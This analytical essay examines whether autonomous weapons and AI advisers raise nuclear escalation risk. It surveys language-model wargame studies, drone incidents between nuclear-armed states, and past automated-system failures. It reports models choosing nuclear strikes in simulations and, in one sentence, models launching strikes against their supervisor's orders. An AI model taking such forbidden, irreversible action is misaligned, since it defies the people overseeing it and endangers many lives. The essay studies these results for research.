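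Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned of the regime's destruction and told that "all options must be considered". Gemini's deliberate strategic war came in the first of these scenarios, where attacking was close to following instructions. Claude began the same scenario against Gemini by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, because it judged the intelligence too uncertain.

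Dustin League and William Dawson describe a smaller test in War on the Rocks. Their models led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The two sides avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

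In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. When asked each crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

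*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Five models recommended launching in nearly every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of English runs when the two sides were level, but in 17% when the prompt was in Japanese.

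All three groups of researchers tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Test | What counts | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, no deadline | Action at or above the tactical nuclear level | 17% of games |
| Tournament, with a deadline | Action at or above the tactical nuclear level | 100% of games |
| Multiple-choice crisis questions | Nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Last move, no retaliation possible, in English | Nuclear launch | 100% of runs |

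Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the instructions and the opponent's behaviour. So none of these rates is a general estimate of how readily a language model would use nuclear weapons.

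### Older and newer models

Studies had found escalation by language models before 2026. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

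*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models built to reason at greater length were not safer.

No one appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with models released later in 2026. Touchent, as well as Jensen and colleagues, tested some models newer than Payne's, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but companies had replaced those too by the end of the year. The later results do not show a steady trend towards restraint or aggression. In the multiple-choice test, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model.

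### Nuclear use when a regional war is being lost

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, describes simulations closer to real war plans. Leo Keay built them to study American nuclear strategy in a war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and in a wider war with China and Russia in 2035. Keay supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Keay repeated this process hundreds of times under varying conditions.

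Nuclear first use tended to occur when conventional defeat in the region looked imminent, rather than when the state was close to collapse. The strikes were usually limited and aimed at military operations, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under heavy damage. If this is right, an army of autonomous weapons could bring its opponent close to nuclear use by winning a regional war, well before it threatened the opponent's survival.

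Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players, but the simulation materials included lessons from human exercises. The model may therefore have repeated what the players had already concluded, which makes the agreement weaker support. The article also does not name the model or give rates, so its result is hard to compare with Payne's.

### Imitated strategists and imagined presidents

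Panda and Reddie argue that models escalate because their training texts contain a lot of deterrence theory and coercive strategy but much less about calming a crisis. If so, a model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him, and its behaviour cannot be independent support for his theory. Payne's set-up made such repetition more likely by giving one side a young, Harvard-educated president and the other an erratic, dramatic premier, both modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals of about 1960. Gemini's description of its unpredictability as a strategic tool therefore partly repeated its brief.

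Payne replies that the same profiles produced very different behaviour in the three models, whichever side they played. The profiles therefore did not determine the outcome, but each model could still be imitating different parts of its training data. Touchent's results also suggest that learned associations matter. In a game Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37% when an English prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead of English.

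A model's role also matters. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined models as analysts predicting what governments would do in the real war with Iran, not as players trying to win a game. In their forecasts, nuclear use was highly unlikely and nuclear threats were plausible.

Imitation would still matter if governments asked such models for advice, because the advice would carry the same bias. AI Frontiers thinks leaders are very unlikely to hand over a nuclear decision or follow a machine against their own judgement. It cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by Jacobs, sees more risk when time is very short, because military planners would have stronger reasons to rely on AI.

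Unlike the language models in these simulations, the software in a drone that recognises a truck and dives at it does not consider its country's reputation or choose between a blockade and a nuclear strike. Such a drone can start a crisis by hitting the wrong target, but Payne's results don't measure how often that would happen. They are relevant only if a government also lets a language model decide how to respond, or relies heavily on its recommendation.

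### What the opponent believed it was facing

These studies provide very little evidence about how an opponent would react to delegation. Payne's models received profiles of human leaders on the other side, so they were not reacting to a machine in charge. A model that escalated against "Premier Beta" might have been more cautious, as the British MPs were in the survey about Estonia, if its instructions had described a computer that nobody could bargain with. Or it might have attacked sooner, to disable the computer before it could act.

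Researchers could test the effect of delegation by changing one line of the instructions to say that software makes the rival's decisions instead of its leader, while keeping the rival's moves the same. Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply and help identify the versions most worth testing. To learn how a government might react, researchers would then need to run those versions with human players, as CSIS did when it varied what its players knew about a rival's AI.

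## Real drone losses and drone attacks involving nuclear-armed states

Several leaders of nuclear-armed states have had to respond to a real drone loss or attack. Their choices are better evidence of what governments do under pressure than surveys, wargames or simulations are. But they are harder to interpret, because no two incidents differ in only one detail. People controlled most of the machines involved.

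### American drones lost to Iran and Russia

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Software flew the drone along a planned route, but operators on the ground could change the route at any time.

The United States prepared air strikes on three Iranian sites, but Trump called them off shortly before they were to begin. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". According to American press reports, US forces attacked Iranian military computers instead. Within days, the United States also imposed new sanctions on Iran's supreme leader.

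An analysis in The World concludes that the incident stayed small because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation partly supports this. The United States nearly carried out the strikes even though no American had died, so the absence of a pilot did not rule out retaliation. Trump objected to killing 150 people over the loss of a drone, but he might have accepted a strike on an unoccupied radar. He also said he suspected that an Iranian officer had fired by mistake, and he had long opposed new wars in the Middle East.

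Iran may have made a similar distinction. The general who commanded its missile forces said that a crewed American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard was flying nearby and that Iran chose not to shoot at it. If that is true, Iran fired partly because the target was uncrewed, which fits the result of Lin-Greenberg's separate wargame on shooting at drones.

In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone. The United States published the drone's video, protested, spoke to Russia's defence minister by telephone and continued its drone flights, though CNN reported that it moved them further from Crimea. If so, Russia pushed American surveillance back a little and suffered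 almost no consequences, which gave it some reason to try again.

Washington found it easier to hold back because nobody died, but it also had a strong reason to do so because it wanted to stay out of the war in Ukraine. Britain had shown similar restraint over a crewed aircraft six months earlier, when a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane that could carry about 30 people. Moscow blamed a technical malfunction, and the British defence secretary publicly accepted that explanation. The BBC later reported that the pilot had believed he had permission to fire. Britain's response resembles the one Leys imagined after a shoot-down blamed on faulty software. But the missile missed, so the incident doesn't show how Britain would have responded to 30 deaths.

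In December 2017, a drone malfunction caused a dispute between two nuclear-armed states, India and China. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (Woodhams and Borrie) describes how an Indian drone crossed the disputed border near Sikkim. China accused India of having "invaded Chinese airspace". India replied that its operators had lost control after a technical failure, and the two governments settled the matter through diplomats. The drone was unarmed and did no known damage, so China gave up little by accepting the explanation.

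### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit four of the bases. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, while Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that independent analysts confirmed 22. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* gives the official Russian figure as 11.

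Two CSIS analyses disagree about how autonomous the drones were. In *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie state that the drones found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. In *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar writes that operators in Ukraine watched through the drones' cameras and steered them over Russia's mobile phone network. A free autopilot program kept the drones steady while commands were delayed. Recognition software, probably trained on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, may have helped the operators aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously.

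The SBU's account lies between the two. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the SBU said the operation combined AI with manual control. It said some drones lost their signal and continued under AI along a planned route, and each warhead went off on reaching "a specifically designated target". This sounds more like last-mile autonomy than a weapon that chooses what to attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described the AI in new Russian and Ukrainian drones that month as limited, which also makes full autonomy less likely. Outsiders cannot easily check the SBU's account because the trucks blew up after the launch, and the SBU has reasons both to advertise its technology and to hide how it works.

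Putin told Trump in a phone call that he would have to respond to Ukraine's drone attacks, but also called peace talks with Ukraine "useful", according to the South China Morning Post's *In Trump call, Putin vows retaliation for Ukraine drone attacks*. On the night of 5 June, Russia attacked Ukraine with 407 drones and 45 missiles, according to Ukrainian air force figures reported by CGTN (2025). The attack killed at least four people and injured 80 across the country. Russia's defence ministry called it a response to "terrorist acts", which The Insider says probably referred to the air base raid.

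Russia's retaliation for Spider's Web is hard to distinguish from the attacks it was already making. It had launched 472 drones the night before the operation, more than it launched in retaliation, although with far fewer missiles. By July it was launching more than 700 drones in a night. Russia also put the damage to its bases at $26 million, according to TechRadar, against Ukraine's estimate of $7 billion, and a government that plays down its losses has less public reason to retaliate.

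Some officials had feared much greater escalation. In Meduza's *Trump’s special envoy warns Ukraine’s ‘bold attack’ on Russian air bases* (2025), the American envoy Keith Kellogg warned that risk levels were "going way up" because nobody could be sure how a state would react to an attack on its nuclear forces. Analysts have since given three main reasons why Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

The raid destroyed very little of Russia's ability to retaliate. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, counts at least seven Tu-95MS bombers lost from a strategic fleet of 60 to 73 aircraft. Strategic bombers make up 12–13% of Russia's nuclear launchers, so Ukraine destroyed a little over 1% of the total. The raid did not damage Russia's land-based missiles or submarines. In the pre-emption model, a loss this small gives Russia little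 reason to rush to use its nuclear weapons.

Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Starchak argues that the bombers had in practice become conventional weapons, and so legitimate targets that no longer carried a nuclear risk.

The attacker's identity may also have mattered. Dahlgren and MacKenzie compare Spider's Web with earlier Ukrainian attacks. When Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023, Moscow issued routine statements. It reacted more sharply when it saw Western help behind an attack. After Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, a deputy foreign minister warned the United States of an "asymmetrical" response. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. The BBC's *Putin will seek revenge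 for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump* reports a Putin aide's statement that Trump told Putin in June 2025 that Ukraine had not warned the United States about Spider's Web. That assurance may have weakened the case for threatening Washington.

One raid is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered, since all three favoured restraint. Ukraine destroyed no nuclear weapons in the radar attack, yet Moscow's language was harsher than after the bomber losses of 2023. The radars exist to detect an American attack, so Russia may have suspected that damage to them would help Washington more than Kyiv. If so, both the type of target and the suspected Western help affected its reaction. None of the three explanations depends on how the drones found their targets.

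Russia's doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Dahlgren and MacKenzie think the Spider's Web raid met this condition, which is doubtful if Russia lost about 1% of its launchers. Mark Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council, also treats the condition as met, and concludes that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks on nuclear forces. But he makes an exception for attacks that threaten a large part of a state's arsenal, which are the attacks that most worry analysts such as Chernavskikh and Palayer. Russia did not respond to the small loss in Spider's Web with nuclear weapons, but this is much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a raid on submarines in port, which Starchak considers possible.

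Russia's restraint may also have made another such attack more likely. According to Starchak, Russian planners had left the bombers in the open partly because they assumed that fear of a nuclear response would protect them. Ukraine's attack showed that this assumption was wrong. Starchak also warned that Russia might make up for its losses by adding missiles or submarines without inspections. The New START treaty, which limited these weapons, expired in February 2026, so this slower response would be harder to see than a retaliatory strike.

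### Mass drone raids on Russia

Ukraine sent large groups of drones into Russia both before and after Spider's Web. In March 2025 Russia reported shooting down 337 in one night, 91 of them over the Moscow region. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Four killed and at least 20 injured as Putin wreaks revenge* (2025) gives the Russian count for the night of 5 June as 174 drones and three missiles, launched at 12 regions and Crimea. Ukraine usually targets oil refineries, airfields and arms factories, though drones also hit apartment blocks.

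People chose nearly all of these targets in advance. Most of the drones followed a programmed route to a set of coordinates, and software guided some of them through the final approach. Russia has responded with jamming, air defence, airport closures and more attacks on Ukrainian cities. It has not used nuclear weapons, even though its 2024 doctrine lists massive drone raids among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use.

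Apart from the narrow reading of that doctrine, one possible explanation is that Russia got used to the raids. The raids grew over three years from a handful of drones to hundreds, so no single night seemed to call for carrying out a nuclear threat. A country that had never been attacked this way might react more strongly if 300 drones arrived on the first night of a crisis.

Many raids without a nuclear response can rule out a high risk per raid, but not a small one. If there had been 100 large raids, each with an independent 1% chance of a nuclear response, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none.

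### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Many were cheap decoys without warheads. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four, the first time NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over allied territory. The worst damage was to a house, and a Polish minister said everything indicated that a missile from a Polish jet had caused it.

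Nothing suggests that the drones that entered Poland chose their own targets. Governments disagreed about whether Russia had sent them there on purpose. Moscow said it had not planned to attack Polish targets, and Belarus said that jamming had thrown some drones off course. The Polish government called the incursion deliberate, while Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border but did not attack the sites from which Russia had launched the drones.

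Nine days later three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them but, unlike with the drones, did not try to shoot them down. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* treats this difference as part of a worldwide pattern. Allied pilots could fire at the drones without first determining what Russia had intended, because a mistake would not kill a crew. Uncertainty about Russia's intent then helped both governments take the matter no further. But the fighter pilots also responded to radio calls and eventually left, whereas a stray drone may have to be shot down to stop it.

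### Drones between India and Pakistan

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the only case here in which two nuclear-armed states sent large numbers of drones against each other. It began on 7 May with Indian missile and guided-bomb attacks on nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian fighter jets, and India later admitted losing some.

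Over the next three days both countries relied heavily on drones. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 of them towards 36 places in one night, perhaps in part to test Indian air defences. India used Israeli-made Harops against Pakistani radars. A Harop circles over an area and then dives at its target. It can home in on a radar's signal by itself, or an operator can guide it through a camera. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous weapons took part. That may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it because neither government has shown which mode India used.

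At first each side mostly tried to shoot down the other's drones. Early on 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied it was taking place. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

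India and Pakistan disagree about what ended the fighting. Trump said the United States had brokered the ceasefire, and Pakistan thanked him for it. India said the two armies' heads of operations had agreed on it between themselves after Pakistan telephoned. Damage to the air bases and fear of what might come next probably mattered to both countries. There is little sign that the drones made the ceasefire easier to reach.

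Lin-Greenberg says drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS. They seem to have done so here, since both sides could keep fighting after the first air battle without risking more pilots. But these intermediate options can help a government escalate as well as stop. India presented its missile strikes on the air bases as a response to attacks that included Pakistani drones, so the drone exchange may have been a step towards the most dangerous day of the conflict. The case also gives little support to the idea that drones replace heavier weapons, because both countries were firing missiles at air bases within four days.

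### Weapons that chose their own targets

Autonomous weapons have already attacked the forces of a nuclear-armed state. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 as probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. The manufacturer said in an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware that the operators had no video from the ten drones and no way to contact them. Ukraine had to send piloted drones afterwards to see what had happened, and they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

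Russia is not known to have reacted to the test, and it probably could not have. Drones were killing its soldiers every day, and commanders in Moscow could not have told from the deaths in the test that no Ukrainian had chosen the victims.

Ukraine has also tried fully autonomous drones on fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, which Russia claims as its own territory. A former Ukrainian defence minister said that these tests had not killed any civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*. The tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's own rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, though the rules may allow exceptions for tests. Again, there is no known Russian response to the drones' autonomy specifically.

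In the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, nuclear-armed Russia attacked Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. The missing antennas alone would not have shown whether the drone chose its own target, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, they would also fit a drone that followed a programmed route. The New York Times published the findings seven weeks after the strike. Ukraine publicised the evidence but is not known to have retaliated for this strike in particular.

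These cases suggest that delegation may make no difference to an opponent in the middle of a large war, because the opponent cannot tell whether a person or a machine decided to fire and is already fighting with most of what it has. A peacetime patrol would be different because a single shot would get the full attention of both governments, and each would have time to ask who or what had fired it.

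### Losing machines and losing people

Governments do often tolerate the loss of a machine. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing how the same rivals behaved when people were aboard or died:

| Rivals | Machine lost or shot at | People aboard or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Russia, 2015 | Turkey shot down a drone, and Russia did nothing | Turkey shot down a bomber and one of its crew died, and Russia imposed sanctions and launched air strikes |
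| Iran and the United States, 2019 | Iran shot down an RQ-4, and Trump cancelled the air strikes | Rockets fired by an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor, and the United States bombed the militia |
| Russia and NATO, 2025 | NATO shot down drones over Poland | NATO intercepted fighters over Estonia without firing |

The World calls the Turkish case a grim test of the difference between drones and crewed aircraft, but the test is not clean because Russia denied that the drone was Russian. A government cannot easily retaliate for the loss of an aircraft it says is not its own, so Russia may have held back to protect its denial rather than because it considered the drone worthless. In the American case, the contractor died six months after the loss of the RQ-4, when relations with Iran had worsened further.

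Israel's conduct in February 2018 is a clear exception to the pattern. Woodhams and Borrie report that Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent crewed aircraft to bomb the Iranian forces it thought had launched the drone. Syrian air defences shot down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel responded with a much larger round of strikes. Israel was the country the drone had entered, not the one that lost it, and it later said the drone had been carrying explosives. Even if a state tolerates the loss of its own drone, the country whose airspace the drone entered may still retaliate.

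Governments also judge an attack by what it hits and how much harm it does. Militias attacked American forces in the Middle East with similar weapons for months. One US Army brigade faced 170 drone attacks between August 2023 and April 2024, according to Dahlgren and MacKenzie. The United States met most attacks of this kind with air defence or limited strikes. In January 2024 a drone much like those used earlier killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded to the deaths by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Even then, it did not strike Iran itself, which backed the militias.

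Spider's Web fits this pattern less well. It did some of the most expensive damage of the war, yet Russia's retaliation was not much larger than its ordinary attacks. A state already fighting at close to full strength may have no heavier conventional response available, so it must either carry on as before or do something far more extreme. Restraint during a war therefore may not predict how a state would behave in a peacetime crisis.

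Researchers also find it easier to study incidents that stayed small. The loss of the RQ-4 has a clear beginning and end, and Trump explained his decision in public. If it had led to a war, historians would be arguing about how much it mattered among many other causes. The sample therefore probably makes drone incidents look safer than they are. It also contains no nuclear use, so nobody can compare incidents that led to nuclear use with those that did not.

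Restraint had other plausible causes in each of these incidents, such as fear of a wider war, doubt about the other side's intent and pressure from allies. Autonomy cannot explain much of the variation in responses, because hardly any of the governments knew they were facing autonomous systems. There is no known case in which a nuclear-armed state lost people to another's autonomous weapon and knew at the time that the weapon was autonomous.

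## What past failures of automated weapons and warning systems show

Investigators have reconstructed several failures of older automated systems in enough detail to separate what the machine did from what people did. The most useful cases are a Soviet false alarm in 1983, an American cruiser's destruction of an airliner in 1988, and the shooting down of allied aircraft by American missile batteries in 2003. None involved a drone searching for its own targets, and none led to a wider war. They are good evidence about how a mistaken attack happens, but weaker evidence about how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to one.

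### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019). The system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%, but he reported a malfunction to his superiors, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

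Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That was a judgement about American intentions, which the satellites could not detect. A 1979 false alarm in the United States needed a similar check, after someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer and it displayed what looked like a real attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack.

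It is unclear how close the 1983 alarm came to starting a war. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. But Petrov could only pass on a warning, and Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch. They might have been ready to believe it. The KGB had a computer program, VRYAN, meant to predict when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to give it reports that matched the leaders' fears, so its results made those fears worse.

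The warning screen also encouraged automation bias. The satellites had detected a flash, but the screen presented it as a missile strike. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that a screen reading "flash" would have left the officer to interpret it, though this would have taken some time.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

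The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the descending jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles of this type worldwide, not just Iraq's. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power without alerting the crew.

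The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have corrected its classification of the jet as the jet's path changed.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traced the error to decisions made years earlier. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he found that tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that this information was never included in the crews' training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

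After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead.

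A person could have prevented each shot. In the first case, the crew trusted a wrong classification. In the second, the officer either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Hawley concludes that an automated system is in effect fully automated when its crew is badly trained.

How reliable the Patriot looks depends on how its errors are counted. American batteries engaged 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, points out that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so about one in 20,000 ended in a shoot-down. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate produced a large share of wrong shots. An armed drone on a peacetime patrol would face a more extreme version of this problem, since it should spare nearly every aircraft it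 meets.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a computerised air-defence system, but the captain gave the order to fire. According to the Navy's findings, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew thought it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter.

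The crew had been in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats minutes earlier. They had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the stress of a real battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

The ship's data on the airliner was largely correct, but the computer may still have contributed to the mistake. *The Vincennes incident* examines whether the computer-assigned tracking numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped. If they were, a sailor who asked for the airliner's altitude by its old number could have read the other aircraft's altitude instead.

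The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, whereas the Vincennes crew misread information that was mostly correct. Software that checked only speed and altitude might not have fired on the airliner. But Flight 655 was also flying towards the warship and did not answer its radio warnings. The software's designers would have needed a rule for such aircraft, and a poor rule could have led to the same result.

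### Perimeter and the idea of an American equivalent

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or at least planned it, so that its leaders would not have to act on an uncertain warning like the one in 1983. Horowitz and colleagues describe how it was meant to work:

1. Soviet leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
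3. If they detected an explosion, the system would check its communications with the military General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers would launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

If this account is right, people still made the final decision, so Perimeter was not strictly an automated nuclear launch system. Some former Soviet officials said in interviews in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had studied or developed such a system but never put it into service. Others said it had been active but were unclear about how automatic it was. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) describes Perimeter as apparently designed to launch the whole remaining arsenal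 once its sensors and a loss of communications confirmed an attack. Ford, a former American arms control official, believes that Russia still has it in service.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it could not deter an American attack. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, who could respond to an ambiguous warning by switching the system on and waiting instead of launching hastily. That would be safer only if the sensors and the officers in the bunker did not make a worse mistake than the leaders would.

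In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider a "dead hand" of its own. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to decide, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response chosen in advance. The Soviet Perimeter system would have waited for nuclear explosions, but a system built to save time would probably have to act on warning data, the source of the false alarms in 1979 and 1983. The United States has not adopted the idea. The 2019 proposal came close to letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, although Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody had seriously proposed doing so.

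### How rare errors add up in a crisis

Even a very reliable weapon can make a mistake if it meets enough aircraft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that autonomous weapons have 2,000 encounters with a rival's forces during a crisis and wrongly attack in one encounter out of every 10,000. If p is the chance of a wrongful attack in each encounter and n is the number of encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

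1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In this example, the chance is about 18%. If a person reviews every shot and catches 90% of the errors, the chance falls to about 2%. If automation bias cuts the share caught to 50%, the chance is about 10%. So a government that assumed its operators caught 90% of errors could underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

Nobody knows what share of errors operators would catch in a real crisis. Horowitz cites laboratory experiments in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed problems it did not point out, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

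Time pressure probably makes this worse. Ford repeats a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Press reports have also claimed that some Israeli operators approved an AI system's suggestions almost automatically during the war in Gaza. Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether either system was working badly.

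The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one encounter doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Weapons running identical software violate this assumption. Suppose the average error rate is still one in 10,000, but every error comes from a single fault that a certain kind of jamming triggers. The jamming occurs in one crisis out of 100, and when it does, the weapons wrongly attack in 1% of their encounters. The chance of any wrongful attack in a given crisis falls from 18% to about 1%. But a crisis with this jamming would produce about 20 wrongful attacks, unless commanders grounded the weapons first.

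The victim could easily mistake 20 attacks in a few hours for an offensive. Human review might not help much, because the same fault could make every operator see the same false target.

Tests would probably miss such a fault unless they recreated the jamming. Even if errors were independent, an army would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000.

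### Whether a victim would accept that the machine did it

Britain accepted that the loss of the Tornado was an accident, but it was America's ally and had unusually good evidence. British investigators had the jet's data recorder and wreckage, and statements from American witnesses. They wrote that they could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American inquiry found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and that nobody was punished. Both governments announced their findings almost 14 months after the shoot-down. A rival would be unlikely to get such access, or to wait that long for an explanation.

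The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the United States apologised for the 1988 shootdown and offered the victims' families compensation, but Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. Iran did not openly retaliate, but it was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq. A stronger state that thought an attack was deliberate might retaliate openly.

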